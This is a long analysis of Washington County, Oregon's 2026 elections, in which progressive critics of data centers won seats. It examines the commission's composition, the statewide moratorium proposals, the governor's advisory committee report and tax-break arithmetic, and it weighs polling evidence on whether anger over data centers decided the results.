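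Her list of supporters shows how closely she worked with the wider opposition. It includes Muñoz, Tammy Carpenter and all three Seeds of Change candidates for the Hillsboro council. It also includes Sam Diaz, the director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, the farmers Aaron Nichols and Jacob Roloff, who were suing alongside her, and Dirk Knudsen, the Hillsboro Herald's editor. Her support extended beyond the left. Both the Working Families Party and a former president of the county Farm Bureau backed her, and the issue of farmland probably brought them together.

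Sinclair often mentioned the county's $20.5 million deficit together with data centers. The two may be loosely connected. The county receives about 17 percent of the property tax in the Hillsboro area described earlier. If data centers avoided about $84 million in tax in a year, the county's share would have been about $14 million before any fees. The county would have collected the full amount only if every company had built the same data centers without the exemption, which nobody can show.

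Sinclair also promised things a county commissioner can't deliver alone, such as lower utility costs and an end to data center tax breaks. Her strongest claim was her record on the Hillsboro council, where she had opposed the industry's tax breaks and expansion onto farmland, sometimes alone, before most politicians in the county took up the issue.

On election night, Callaway led by a few dozen votes, with 49.7 percent to Sinclair's 49.5. As in the chair's race, the later ballots favored the progressive, and Sinclair declared victory on November 11. Her win is better evidence of anger over data centers than Fai's win is, because the issue was central to her campaign and her opponent had a record on it. But Callaway won about half the votes in the first count, so many voters in the district were evidently willing to elect the mayor who had presided over the program.

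### Who sits on the new commission

Only one county commission seat changed parties in 2026, and the new majority depends on two others that neither November race decided. Brannan wrote that progressives had "flipped" Washington County, but in American politics that word usually means that a seat or government has passed from one party to the other.

| Seat | Before the election | From January 2027 | What changes |
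|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Kathryn Harrington, until she resigned | Nafisa Fai | From a backer of Treece to a progressive |
| District 1 | Nafisa Fai | Vacant when Fai becomes chair | Depends on her replacement |
| District 2 | Pam Treece | The winner of the May primary | Depends on the new commissioner |
| District 3 | Jason Snider | Jason Snider | Nothing |
| District 4 | Jerry Willey | Kipperlyn Sinclair | From the last Republican to a progressive |

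Treece lost the race for chair, and she will also leave her District 2 seat when her term expires at the end of the year. Her successor must have won the seat outright in May, because the only commission races in November were for chair and District 4. District 2 covers Helvetia, a farming area north of Hillsboro, along with Bethany, Cedar Mill, Rock Creek and parts of Hillsboro and Beaverton.

The commission will have no Republican members for the first time in decades, OPB reported. Republicans controlled it within the past decade, but the loss of their last seat has little to do with data centers. Fai, Treece and Snider, none of them Republicans, already formed a majority before 2026. Willey's seat, the last held by a Republican, would probably have gone to a non-Republican whoever won, since Callaway belonged to the moderate camp and the local press did not treat the race as a contest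 between parties.

The chair's office and District 4 flipped in the sense that they changed factions. OPB wrote in September that the county's leaders had for years been either Republicans or moderate, business-friendly Democrats. Progressives have now won both seats. Elsewhere in the county, Democrats kept the two legislative seats that Muñoz and Carpenter won, and the Hillsboro council seats are nonpartisan, so "flip" can only mean a change of faction in those races too.

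Fai and Sinclair won two of the commission's five seats, one short of a majority. Fai's victory keeps Treece from having a vote, but it does not by itself add a progressive one, because Fai gives up her District 1 seat to become chair. Sinclair's victory does add a progressive vote. Snider endorsed Treece, so he is unlikely to be a third vote on a disputed question, though he might well support particular limits on data centers.

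### The vacancy in District 1

To become chair, Fai has to resign from her District 1 seat with two years left in her term. In Oregon, a county's remaining commissioners usually appoint someone to fill a vacancy, but Washington County has its own charter, which could set different rules, such as requiring an election.

If the commissioners make the appointment, the date Fai leaves her District 1 seat determines which commissioners choose her successor. Had she resigned soon after the count, the outgoing commission could have made the choice. Its other district members were Treece and two commissioners who had endorsed Treece. Fai therefore has a good reason to stay in District 1 until she takes office as chair. From January, the choice would fall to Fai, Sinclair, Snider and the new commissioner from District 2.

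That commissioner could decide which camp controls the county. If the commissioner sided with Fai and Sinclair, the three could appoint another progressive and hold four of the five seats. Siding with Snider would tie the commission at two votes each, and both camps would have to accept a compromise candidate. Until someone fills the seat, Fai and Sinclair could block a SIP agreement by themselves, because a tied vote is not a majority, but they would need a third vote to pass a moratorium.

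## What the winners planned, and the disputes before they took office

The winners wanted a far broader halt than Hillsboro or the county could adopt. For the Street Roots article of December 2, Brannan interviewed five of them, including Myrna Muñoz, about their plans for the coming year. Their main goal at the state level was a three-year moratorium on new data centers, to give policymakers time to study the industry and write laws for it. All five planned to restrain data centers and tackle the cost of living, and many of them saw the two as directly related, presumably because of the electricity bills and lost tax revenue that residents had complained about all year.

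Muñoz told Brannan that Washington County was "honestly a shit show right now because we've been sold out to these corporations." She hoped the winners could work as a team to make it friendlier to working families. Sam Diaz, the director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, told Brannan that the results proved the state "is hungry for a new direction for our economy." Diaz had an interest in that reading, because his organization helps lead the campaign for the moratorium. According to its fundraising page, *Data Center Reform Fund*, the nonprofit leads a statewide coalition called Stand Up to Data Centers Oregon with 10 partner organizations. The fund also supports the lawsuit over Hillsboro's tax breaks, in which Kipperlyn Sinclair and Tammy Carpenter are plaintiffs.

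Brannan described the winners as deep in political wrangling while still learning their new jobs. Their clearest disagreements in early December were with people outside the group. On the day the article appeared, a committee appointed by Governor Tina Kotek gave her its report. The committee agreed with the winners on secrecy and farmland, and partly on tax breaks, but it had decided months earlier not to recommend a moratorium.

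### The moratorium bill

Four Democratic legislators announced in August that they would propose the moratorium in the 2027 session. *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*, reposted by the southern Oregon climate group SOCAN, names them as Senators Jeff Golden and Courtney Neron Misslin and Representatives Lesly Muñoz and Farrah Chaichi. Golden had planned to exclude data centers from Kotek's enterprise zone bill in February. Chaichi represents Beaverton, so the moratorium proposal had a sponsor from Washington County before Carpenter and Myrna Muñoz won their seats.

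The legislators' bill would pause new large data centers. On September 8, demonstrators at the state capitol in Salem asked for a halt on "new and expanding large-scale data centers", according to Food and Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The difference would matter a great deal in Hillsboro, where seven of the 11 sites in the spring tax-break applications already had data centers. Companies could keep expanding those sites if the halt didn't cover expansions.

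Much would also depend on how legislators defined "large". By August, only New York had passed a statewide moratorium, according to News From The States. It lasts a year and covers new data centers that use at least 20 megawatts. Oregon could easily copy that threshold, since the POWER Act uses about the same one for its data center rate class. But a company could then build several smaller data centers instead of one big one, unless the law counted them together. Legislators would also have to decide whether a chip factory could have its own servers, a question that caused a lot of trouble for Janeen Sollman's farmland bill.

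Columbia Riverkeeper's *Take Action*, a form letter for supporters to send to their legislators, calls for the pause so that Oregon can examine the effects of data centers before it allows more. The group's main concerns are water, the state's clean energy goals and harm to communities.

| Proposal | What it would halt | Length | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four legislators' bill | New large data centers | Three years | A vote in the 2027 session |
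| The September rally's demand | New and expanding large data centers | Three years | A state law |
| The moratorium Kotek supported | Construction of new data centers | Temporary | A state law |
| Kotek's executive order | Approvals on state land and in state buildings | One year | Nothing further |

A moratorium's starting date could matter as much as its length. Oregon laws normally take effect on the 91st day after a session ends, which would be fall 2027, however early legislators pass them. Companies used the equivalent waiting period in spring 2026 to secure 17 tax breaks, and would have a similar incentive to file building applications ahead of a moratorium. Legislators can avoid the wait by declaring an emergency, which lets a law take effect at once. The state constitution forbids this for tax laws, but a halt on construction is not a tax law.

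### How Kotek and Drazan came to support a moratorium

Kotek's position on data centers changed a lot in six months. In February she wanted to let them keep longer tax breaks, and in March she accepted a one-year pause on some of the tax breaks. By August she was calling Oregon a "cheap date" for the industry and supporting local moratoriums, according to *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (Nanguneri, 2026). She still thought the state should have more data centers "over time", as long as companies managed their energy and water properly and paid good wages.

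Her opponent in the governor's race, Republican state senator Christine Drazan, said that communities should be free to turn data centers away, but she opposed an "arbitrary moratorium". Drazan also said she would keep the existing tax breaks, though she acknowledged that the enterprise zone rules had made it "uniquely possible" for data centers to take advantage of them.

Each candidate attacked the other's record. A Drazan advertisement accused Kotek of having "rolled out the red carpet" for data centers with more than a billion dollars in tax breaks, according to Axios' *Kotek and Drazan spar over data centers*. Nanguneri traced a similar charge to a 2012 vote in which Kotek, then a state representative, supported a bill that taxes data centers in enterprise zones only on their physical property, not on the value of their brand or network. Kotek's campaign replied that Drazan had voted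 against the POWER Act. Both attacks were accurate but incomplete, and neither candidate had consistently opposed the industry.

On September 8, Kotek joined the demonstrators in Salem and said she now supported a statewide moratorium. OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reported that she told a cheering crowd legislators should act. Food and Water Watch, which supported the rally, counted hundreds of people, while News From The States' *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026) put the crowd at roughly 100. Jacob Roloff, one of the Washington County farmers suing over the tax breaks, ran the event.

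Kotek also signed an executive order that day that pauses approvals of data centers on state land or in state buildings for one year (Baumhardt, 2026, *Kotek pauses data centers on state land*). The order took effect without the legislature, but it affects very little of the industry. Hillsboro's data centers are mostly on private industrial land. David Sykes, who chairs the Morrow County commission in eastern Oregon, told OPB that the state could do what it wanted with its own land. Local officials there expected projects already planned near the town of Boardman to go ahead.

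Drazan announced her support for a moratorium within hours of Kotek, according to Dake and VanderHart (2026), in *OPB Politics Now*. Axios still listed her as an opponent of a statewide moratorium that week, perhaps because it was summarizing her earlier position or because she meant a narrower halt. Either way, the two candidates' positions had ended up much closer than their advertisements implied.

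Kotek appears to have won the election. In December she wanted data center reforms passed within 60 days of the start of the 2027 session, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026), and a governor about to leave office would have had little reason to set a deadline. If she did win, the moratorium's supporters will have a governor who has publicly endorsed a moratorium, though not necessarily a three-year one. She endorsed it eight weeks before the election, and she may prefer a package of new rules if legislators can pass one quickly.

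### The advisory committee's report

Kotek had asked the Data Center Advisory Committee for recommendations by October 2026, according to the State of Oregon's *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*. The state's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* lists seven members. The co-chairs were Margaret Hoffman, of a regional power planning council, and Michael Jung, an energy policy specialist. The other five were two academics, an investor, the director of a business group concerned with climate change, and the chair of Umatilla County's commission.

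In August, as the committee finished its public discussions, Hoffman made clear that it would not recommend any moratorium, News From The States reported. So Kotek went further in September than her advisers were willing to.

The committee was also supposed to produce a cost-benefit analysis of data centers by the middle of that month. Kotek changed the assignment, and the committee instead published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions", according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Nine months in, Kotek's Data Center Advisory Committee shares many questions* that the public could comment until October 24. The final report came out on December 2, a month after the election, so voters chose a governor and a legislature without knowing what the committee would recommend. The comment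 period explains much of the delay.

The committee's main tax proposal was to halve the tax breaks for future data centers, but reports differ on what would be halved. McNamara's *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (2026) describes a 50 percent cut in incentives, along with limits on how long they last. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026) describes halving their duration. The reports also differ on the proposed school fee, which would be 30 percent of the tax a company would owe without any incentive, according to McNamara, or 30 percent of the tax it avoids, according to The Portland Focal.

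The table below applies the proposal to the hypothetical $500 million data center described earlier, assuming the committee meant to exempt half the tax each year. Without an exemption, the data center would owe $8,203,100 a year in Hillsboro.

| One exempt year | Property tax | Fees | Total | Share of full tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules, years 1–3 | $0 | $2,707,023 | $2,707,023 | 33% |
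| Proposal, school fee on the avoided tax | $4,101,550 | $1,230,465 | $5,332,015 | 65% |
| Proposal, school fee on the full tax | $4,101,550 | $2,460,930 | $6,562,480 | 80% |

The company would pay at least about twice what it does now, not counting any community service fee the city kept. Schools would also receive money from the fee in the first year. Under Hillsboro's existing terms, schools get nothing from fees until the fourth year, and data centers can no longer have a fourth year.

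The committee would also limit equipment incentives to a company's initial purchases, so replacement servers would be taxable. This proposal has received less notice but might raise more money over time. Under the three-year limit in HB 4084 alone, a company that replaced its servers every four years could pay property tax on them in only one year out of four. If incentives covered only initial purchases, it could avoid tax on the first set and would then pay every year. Many of the spring 2026 applications from existing data centers might have qualified for little under such a rule.

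These changes could take effect almost immediately after the pause in HB 4084, which ends 90 days after the 2027 session. A new tax law would normally start the next day.

The committee agreed with the industry's opponents about secrecy. It would forbid local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements that hide a project's use of public resources, and would require companies to name their ultimate parent in permit and tax-break applications. Two of the 17 Hillsboro applications came from companies called SI POR03E and SI POR03F, names that reveal very little to residents. Oregon's U.S. senators, Wyden and Merkley, had also written that many Oregonians were seriously concerned about a lack of transparency. The change would need state legislation, because current law forbids Hillsboro to publish an applicant's name when it posts the terms of an exemption.

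The committee proposed to bar data centers from the two most valuable classes of farmland. It also proposed a clean energy requirement for new data centers, monthly reports on water use, and an industry-funded state office to oversee these measures. The Portland Focal's two articles differ on whether a proposed 1,500-foot zone around homes and schools would be an outright buffer or an area where projects get closer review. Diana Jackson, who complained during her campaign about a data center near her children's school, would presumably prefer the buffer.

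Hoffman told The Portland Focal that Oregon needed "to send a clear market signal" about the standards data centers must meet. That is a reasonable argument against a moratorium, since companies can plan for a strict rule more easily than for a pause followed by unknown rules. Supporters of the moratorium can reply that the state still lacks the cost-benefit analysis Kotek originally asked for. A company that builds in 2027 will also stay for decades, regardless of what Oregon learns by 2030.

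Diaz also went further than the committee on taxes. When Hoffman presented the report to legislators on December 3, Diaz urged them to end the tax breaks altogether and spend the money on public infrastructure such as high-speed rail. He called this "very much a 'yes' agenda". Sinclair had also promised to end the tax breaks, so the committee's proposal gave her only part of what she wanted. She and her allies will have to decide whether to support it as a first step or hold out for more.

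### What the winners could do, and whose help they needed

The moratorium depends most on Muñoz and Carpenter, who will have two of the legislature's 90 votes. If all four sponsors are still in office in January, the two newcomers will bring the number of declared supporters to three in each chamber. A bill needs 16 votes in the Senate and 31 in the House, so they would need 13 more senators and 28 more representatives, and then Kotek's signature.

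| Goal | Who decides | What the winners still need |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide moratorium | Legislature and governor | Majorities in both chambers and Kotek's signature |
| Smaller tax breaks, or none | Legislature and governor | The same |
| Tighter zoning and enterprise zone terms in Hillsboro | City council | One vote besides the three Seeds of Change members |
| No new Strategic Investment Program (SIP) agreements with data centers | County commission, and the city council for sites inside a city | Nothing for now if Fai and Sinclair can force a tie |
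| Cancellation of the 17 approvals | Circuit court | A ruling |
| Lower electricity bills | Oregon Public Utility Commission, under state law | A decision by regulators, or a new law |

The local winners can act sooner than the legislators, but their powers are narrower. In 2027 Hillsboro's council will rewrite its terms for enterprise zone exemptions and decide how to spend the fees. The council can make data centers harder to build and less profitable in the city, but it can't lower the statewide limits on tax breaks or stop a company from building in another county.

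Sinclair is a plaintiff in the lawsuit against Washington County, which she will help govern from January. The county will probably have to keep her out of confidential meetings with its lawyers about the case, although she sued in a personal capacity and is not asking for damages. Carpenter won't have this problem in the legislature, because it is not a party to the lawsuit.

A new majority on the Hillsboro council could also tell the city's lawyers to seek a settlement, but that would not necessarily end the case. The companies are also parties, and they would presumably defend contracts worth millions of dollars even if the city did not. The county could also continue without the city, so the 17 approvals still depend more on a judge's ruling than on the election.

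### Whether the newcomers are ready

After the election, critics told OPB that the progressives lacked the experience to handle the region's largest problems. OPB noted that some of the progressives had spent little or no time in public office. Delgado replied that his slate was "prepared to deliver" the change that voters wanted.

The criticism fits some of the winners much better than others. Fai, Sinclair, Carpenter and Jackson had all held public posts, and Jackson's time on the planning commission is useful preparation for a council that will spend much of 2027 on zoning. Neither Carpenter nor Muñoz had been a legislator, and passing a contested bill in a first session is hard for anyone, but experienced legislators were already sponsoring the bill the two cared about most.

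Sollman had far more experience in the legislature than her successor, but her farmland bill failed. Experience may still matter, because badly written city rules may not survive a lawsuit. Hillsboro had already delayed some of its new standards to finish the studies it needed to defend them.

### Jobs, and where the projects would go

The building trades will be a more difficult opponent in Salem than the data center industry, because so many Democrats depend on their support. John Horvick, a pollster, told Willamette Week that Democrats are typically "close to the trade unions" and want to help them with construction projects, according to Axios. Construction unions had opposed the pause on tax breaks in March, but the legislature passed it easily. That vote is encouraging for the moratorium's supporters, but a moratorium would take away construction work for as long as it lasted, while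 the pause on tax breaks only makes some projects less profitable.

Albertine and Held (2026), in *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, a presentation from the state's economic development agency, put the industry's direct contribution in 2025 at 7,600 jobs with average pay of about $213,000. That average makes the residents' complaint about wages of $16.62 an hour look misplaced. The agency estimated indirect contributions at 1.7 to 2 times the direct ones. Hillsboro has cited PwC's figures for 2023, which imply about four indirect jobs for every direct one, much higher than the state's estimate.

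The roughly $450 million in statewide tax breaks works out to about $59,000 a year for each of the 7,600 jobs. The figure for Hillsboro's exempt companies was nearly $300,000. The state's count probably includes many people who don't work at an exempt data center, which would explain some of the difference. Even at $59,000, a legislator could fairly ask whether the money would create more jobs elsewhere, which is essentially Diaz's reply to the unions. That reply is less persuasive to an electrician because the rail projects don't exist yet.

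The president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, registered a campaign called Oregon Connects, whose advertisements presented data centers as paying their own costs. Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy replied, in an email that OPB quoted, that companies paying their own way would not accept such large property tax breaks every year. He wanted the state to publish how much tax each company pays. The two sides were partly talking about different costs, since a company can pay for its own power lines under the POWER Act and still avoid most of its property tax.

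Another objection is that a moratorium moves data centers to places less able to resist them. In *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, a guide for campaigners, the AI Now Institute accepts that local halts may push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections, and gives this as a reason for a statewide halt. A statewide halt would prevent a company refused in Hillsboro from going to Boardman, but not from going to another state. Data centers that need Hillsboro's undersea cables and nearby customers would probably wait, while those that mainly need cheap land and power could leave.

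A statewide halt would also heavily affect parts of Oregon that did not ask for it. Hoffman told legislators that the industry's job and tax benefits were concentrated in central and eastern Oregon. A rural county that wants a data center might reasonably resent losing one because of a dispute over farmland outside Portland. Opinion there varies, though, and Jim Doherty, a rancher from Morrow County, spoke at the September rally for the moratorium.

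## Did anger over data centers decide the elections?

Brannan claims that fury over data centers drove the progressives' victories. This could mean that the moderates would have won if data centers had never become an issue, which is probably true of some contests and false of others. It could also mean only that the issue helped the winners recruit candidates, work together and raise money, whether or not it changed any result. This weaker claim is well supported on working together, less well on recruitment and poorly on money.

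### What Oregonians told pollsters

Brannan's broadest evidence is a survey by DHM Research, a nonpartisan Oregon polling firm. He called it an August poll, but only the results came out in August. The interviews ran from July 23 to 28, the same week that Hillsboro's council halted new data center applications. DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 600 registered voters, by telephone or through an online form sent by text message. The firm paid for the survey itself, according to VanderHart's *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (2026).

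DHM Research's *DHM Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) breaks the answers down by party and region. The last column is for the three counties around Portland, including Washington County.

| | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Other voters | Portland area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose tax breaks for AI data centers | 73% | 83% | 54% | 77% | 75% |
| Have a negative impression of data centers | 71% | 83% | 58% | 69% | 71% |
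| Support a temporary halt on new AI data centers | 66% | 77% | 51% | 67% | 66% |
| People in the sample | 600 | 192 | 144 | 264 | 253 |

The margin of error is 4 percentage points for the whole sample and about 8 for Republicans, so it is unclear whether most Republicans wanted a halt.

Brannan described these results loosely. He wrote that 66 percent wanted cities to ban data center construction, but DHM asked about a "temporary halt" and did not mention cities. The 71 percent had a negative impression of data centers, which is milder than opposing them. He also called the findings consistent across parties. Majorities of both parties opposed tax breaks, but the share was 29 points higher among Democrats.

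The tax-break result is the most impressive of the three because the question's wording favored the industry. It described the tax breaks as a way to attract data centers "and the construction and tech jobs they bring", yet 55 percent of voters strongly opposed them. About half had a very negative impression of data centers, so "fury" is a fair word for a large part of the public, though not for all of the 71 percent.

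Some of this was probably anger at AI in general. DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI* reports that 81 percent of people with a negative view of AI wanted a halt, compared with 40 percent of those with a positive view. Even among people with a positive view, 51 percent opposed the tax breaks. A candidate who attacked the tax breaks could therefore appeal to more people than one who attacked the technology.

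Opinion had changed little by the fall. In a second DHM survey, which OPB commissioned and cites in *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026), nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban, and more than 70 percent opposed a data center near their home.

### Why these polls can't explain the county's votes

Someone can dislike data centers and still base their vote on something else. DHM's published results include no question about how people planned to vote or how much data centers would affect their choice. The firm may have asked about this in the 19 other questions it withheld.

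The county's results show that many people voted on issues other than data centers. Steve Callaway, who was on Hillsboro's council when it renewed the tax break program, won about 48.5 percent of the vote in District 4. Suppose 75 percent of voters there opposed tax breaks, the same rate as in the Portland area. Even if Callaway won all of the other 25 percent, the remaining 23.5 points must have come from people who opposed tax breaks, or nearly a third of all opponents. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 points of Pam Treece's 49 percent in the race for chair came from people who wanted a halt on new data centers.

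The survey also can't show whether people in Washington County were unusually angry. The county has about a third of the Portland area's population, so perhaps 80 respondents lived there, too few for a useful estimate. Views in the Portland area as a whole were almost the same as in the rest of Oregon. Living near data centers may affect people's views less than one would expect. A survey by Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, found that voters in counties with data centers had views close to those of voters in general. Voters in rural counties with heated debates over data centers were much more opposed to having one in their community.

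If anger over data centers was about as common in Salem or Eugene as in Hillsboro, anger alone can't explain why Hillsboro's politics changed so much. Washington County also had the 17 tax-break approvals, the farmland bill and a group of candidates who made data centers a central issue.

The July survey shows no sign that anger drew people to the polls in May. Of those who voted in the primary, 52 percent strongly opposed tax breaks, compared with 61 percent of those who did not vote. But most Oregonians had no contest like Myrna Muñoz's on their ballot, so these figures are weak evidence about Hillsboro.

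### How large an effect each contest would have needed

The strong reading is easier to believe where the margin was small. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale:

1. Suppose some voters chose a candidate only because of data centers, and would otherwise have split evenly.
2. Suppose they divided as the Portland area did on a halt, with 66 percent for the industry's critic and 25 percent for the opponent. Every 100 such voters would then add 41 votes to the critic's lead.
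3. Dividing the winner's lead by 41 percent gives the share of all voters who would have had to decide this way to account for the whole lead.

For the two May primaries, the table uses the split among Democrats, 77 percent to 17, which adds a net 60 votes per 100. Only the chair's result is certified. The figure for Sinclair's lead comes from Focal News' *Kipperlyn Sinclair Wins Washington County District 4 Commissioner Race* (2026).

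| Contest | Winner's lead | Share of voters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nafisa Fai and Pam Treece, county chair | 0.3 points | Under 1% |
| Kipperlyn Sinclair and Steve Callaway, District 4 | 2.2 points | 5% |
| Tammy Carpenter and Ashley Hartmeier-Prigg, May primary | 4.4 points | 7% |
| Myrna Muñoz and Janeen Sollman, May primary | 5.6 points | 9% |
| Diana Jackson and Luis Garcia, Hillsboro council | 20.2 points | 49% |

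The real shares would have to be higher, because many people angry about data centers were on the left and would have voted for the progressive anyway. The order of the contests is more informative than the exact numbers.

At least one voter in 100 likely chose between Fai and Treece because of data centers, so the strong reading is probably true of the chair's race. But it could be true of several other factors at the same time. Fai won by 745 votes, so if five factors had each gained her 1,000 votes, removing any one of them would have made her lose.

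In District 4, anger over data centers would have had to shift more votes to decide the race, but a large shift was also more likely there because Sinclair had made the issue central to her campaign and Callaway had a record on it. The case that this anger decided the result is probably stronger here than in any other November contest.

Muñoz needed an even bigger effect. The best evidence for one is that Sollman's constituents talked mostly about data centers when she went door to door. If even one in ten of her constituents voted based on the issue, that could have been enough. Carpenter heard similar complaints, though her voters may have chosen her for her broader politics. All of these conversations took place before the May primary, so they are weaker evidence about November, when a larger electorate chose among different candidates.

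The claim that anger over data centers decided the elections is hardest to defend in the Hillsboro council races, even though most of the data centers are there. The issue could account for Jackson's whole lead only if about half of the voters had chosen on it alone. One of her opponents, Cristian Salgado, had voted for the moratorium, so voters did not have a clear choice on the issue either. Karim Delgado and Dorian Russell also won comfortably. Opposition to data centers may well have enlarged these victories, but it is unlikely to have decided them.

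Almost any Democrat would have won the two legislative seats in November, so if anger over data centers decided who holds them, it did so in the May primaries.

### The defeat of well-known moderates

Sam Diaz of 1000 Friends of Oregon told Brannan that the winners "beat out some very established candidates". That description fits Sollman, Callaway and Treece, who had all held office for years. Opponents could also point to Sollman's and Callaway's connections to the industry's growth. Treece is a weaker example of the backlash OPB described against "establishment politicians" who gave the industry generous tax breaks, because the county commission never voted on the enterprise zone exemptions.

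Brannan also called the results "a landslide of victories". There were many, but two of the most important were narrow. If a few thousand people had voted differently, moderates would have won control of the county commission, and the same public anger would have looked much less powerful.

Being well known may also have been a disadvantage in 2026 for reasons unrelated to data centers. In DHM's July survey, 60 percent of voters thought Oregon was on the wrong track, up from 47 percent the previous September. The share who rated the state's economy as poor rose from 54 to 76 percent. Voters this unhappy might have turned against established politicians regardless of local issues.

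### Other explanations

OPB's September survey of 915 likely voters found that they were mainly worried about issues other than data centers. OPB (2026) named rising costs, high taxes, homelessness and poor leadership as major factors. *Cost of Living and High Taxes Top Oregon Voter Concerns* (McNamara, 2026) listed the cost of living, taxes, housing and jobs as the top concerns. Neither list included data centers.

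This is weaker evidence against the strong reading than it seems, because at least two of those worries are connected to data centers. Residents blamed them for higher electricity bills and resented their tax breaks. A voter who chose Muñoz because of a power bill was voting on both the cost of living and data centers. Fai's remarks after the result was certified suggest how the issues overlapped. She told OPB that she "ran to make life more affordable for everyone in Washington County", and her priorities were housing, resisting federal immigration enforcement and lowering utility costs, the only one of the three that has much to do with data centers.

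OPB attributed the progressives' success partly to a nationwide shift to the left, largely in opposition to President Trump. According to OPB's *5 takeaways for Oregon and Washington after Tuesday’s election* (2026), Oregon Democrats also appeared to have kept the governor's office, which they have held for four decades.

A swing from Republicans to Democrats does not directly explain why one Democrat beats another, but it could have helped Fai and Sinclair by bringing out more left-wing voters or by making people want a more combative candidate. The September survey fits the second possibility. Only 37 percent of voters viewed Trump favorably, but only 38 percent viewed Governor Kotek favorably. Her support in the Portland area was 54 percent, compared with about 61 percent in the 2022 election. Many voters there disliked the president but were not enthusiastic about the Democrats in charge,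 which is a good situation for a progressive running against a moderate.

**Immigration enforcement** is a serious rival explanation in the chair's race because Fai and Treece also differed on it. The margin was only 745 votes, so that difference could easily have decided the race. It is a much less convincing explanation for Sollman's defeat, given what her constituents wanted to talk about.

Unions were probably essential in May, when they paid for much of the campaign against Sollman. In the chair's race, public employee unions helped Fai, but she raised about $116,000 less than Treece. Money alone therefore can't explain her win, although union volunteers and endorsements might have made up for some of the gap.

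The Washington County Democrats endorsed 17 candidates. OPB reported that 15 of them had won by November 13, and Fai's victory raised the total to at least 16. Not every endorsed candidate was a progressive or had an opponent with a record on data centers. The success rate suggests that the party's support itself helped, or that 2026 was a good year for the candidates it chose. It also reflects which contests the party chose, since candidates in safe seats usually win.

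The party's endorsement was probably most useful in the nonpartisan races. In DHM's survey, 58 percent of voters thought the Democratic Party was more likely to support a halt on new data centers, and 17 percent thought the Republican Party was. Republicans agreed, by 43 percent to 30. But a voter who wanted a halt could not use party affiliation to choose between Fai and Treece, who were both Democrats. That voter could use the endorsement in the party's flier instead, so the endorsement and the issue may have made each other more effective.

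Kathryn Harrington's resignation and her gesture at Fai could have cost Treece several hundred votes, enough to change the result of that race. There is no obvious reason they would have hurt Callaway or helped anyone in Hillsboro.

No other single explanation accounts for all of the results better than anger over data centers does. The national mood is the broadest alternative, but it does not explain why Sollman lost in the primary when nearly every other Democratic incumbent won. Anger over data centers explains that defeat well, but it does not explain Jackson's 20-point win in a race where the incumbent had voted to halt new data centers.

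### Whether the industry's critics ran ahead of other Democrats

If anger over data centers changed how people voted, the industry's strongest critics should have done better than similar candidates on the same ballot. The two commission races allow a rough comparison because both had a progressive against a moderate, but data centers were a bigger issue in Sinclair's race than in Fai's.

OPB put Treece's election-night lead over Fai at 3 points, somewhat less than in the 8 p.m. results, and Callaway's lead over Sinclair at only 0.2. By November 12, Fai led by less than 0.2 points and Sinclair by 2.2. Sinclair's margin was therefore better than Fai's by about three points on election night and two on the later count. District 4 had previously elected the commission's last Republican and includes much of the county's farmland. If it is less favorable to progressives than the county as a whole,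 Sinclair's advantage over Fai was larger than the difference in their margins.

This is modest evidence that the issue helped, because Sinclair also represented Hillsboro on its council and Callaway was a different opponent from Treece. Using Fai's share of the vote within District 4 would make the comparison fairer, since the same people would be choosing in both races. If Sinclair outperformed Fai most in precincts near data centers or threatened farmland, the national mood would be an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected both candidates.

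Kotek is a poor benchmark. She was unpopular, so a Democrat could run ahead of her for reasons unrelated to data centers, and she had endorsed a statewide moratorium herself. For Muñoz and Carpenter, a better comparison would be Democrats in similar legislative districts who said little about the industry.

Turnout figures are harder to interpret. Among voters under 30, 62 percent had a very negative impression of data centers, compared with 39 percent of those 65 and over. Younger people also tend to return their ballots late, and both Fai and Sinclair gained as officials counted the later ballots. One would expect those gains if anger over data centers brought out younger voters, but one would also expect them if nobody had mentioned data centers, because younger voters are further to the left. An exit poll that asked people why they voted as they did would be more useful, though people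 are not always good at identifying their own reasons.

### How the issue helped the campaigns

The best evidence for the weak reading is that opposition to data centers united people from different political groups. Sinclair and Carpenter joined the same lawsuit, Carpenter and Muñoz signed the same petition, and Sinclair's supporters ranged from the Working Families Party to a former president of the county Farm Bureau. Immigration enforcement and unemployment pay for strikers would not have united democratic socialists and farmers, and it is hard to think of another local issue that would have.

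The evidence is mixed on whether data centers prompted candidates to run. OPB reported that some of the newcomers presented themselves as working-class activists opposing data centers and corporate interests. Nine people ran for the three Hillsboro seats, and they had to decide in July and August, when the council was dealing with little but data centers. The timing suggests that the issue encouraged some of them. But Fai and Sinclair were already in office, and Carpenter had first run for the legislature in 2022, so data centers did not bring those three into politics.

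The claim about money is the weakest. Unions that were angry about strike pay and school funding supplied about 82 percent of the money that three large groups spent to help Muñoz in May. That money helped spread a message about data centers, but the unions do not seem to have given it because of data centers.

### Data centers in other states' campaigns

Campaigns elsewhere also treated data centers as a liability for candidates of both parties in 2026. In August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee warned that support for data centers was becoming a problem for its candidate in Ohio. The committee wrote in its memo that campaigns could not repair the industry's "toxic brand", according to Nanguneri. The Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin attacked the Democrat for having spoken in favor of making the state a global hub for data centers and AI.

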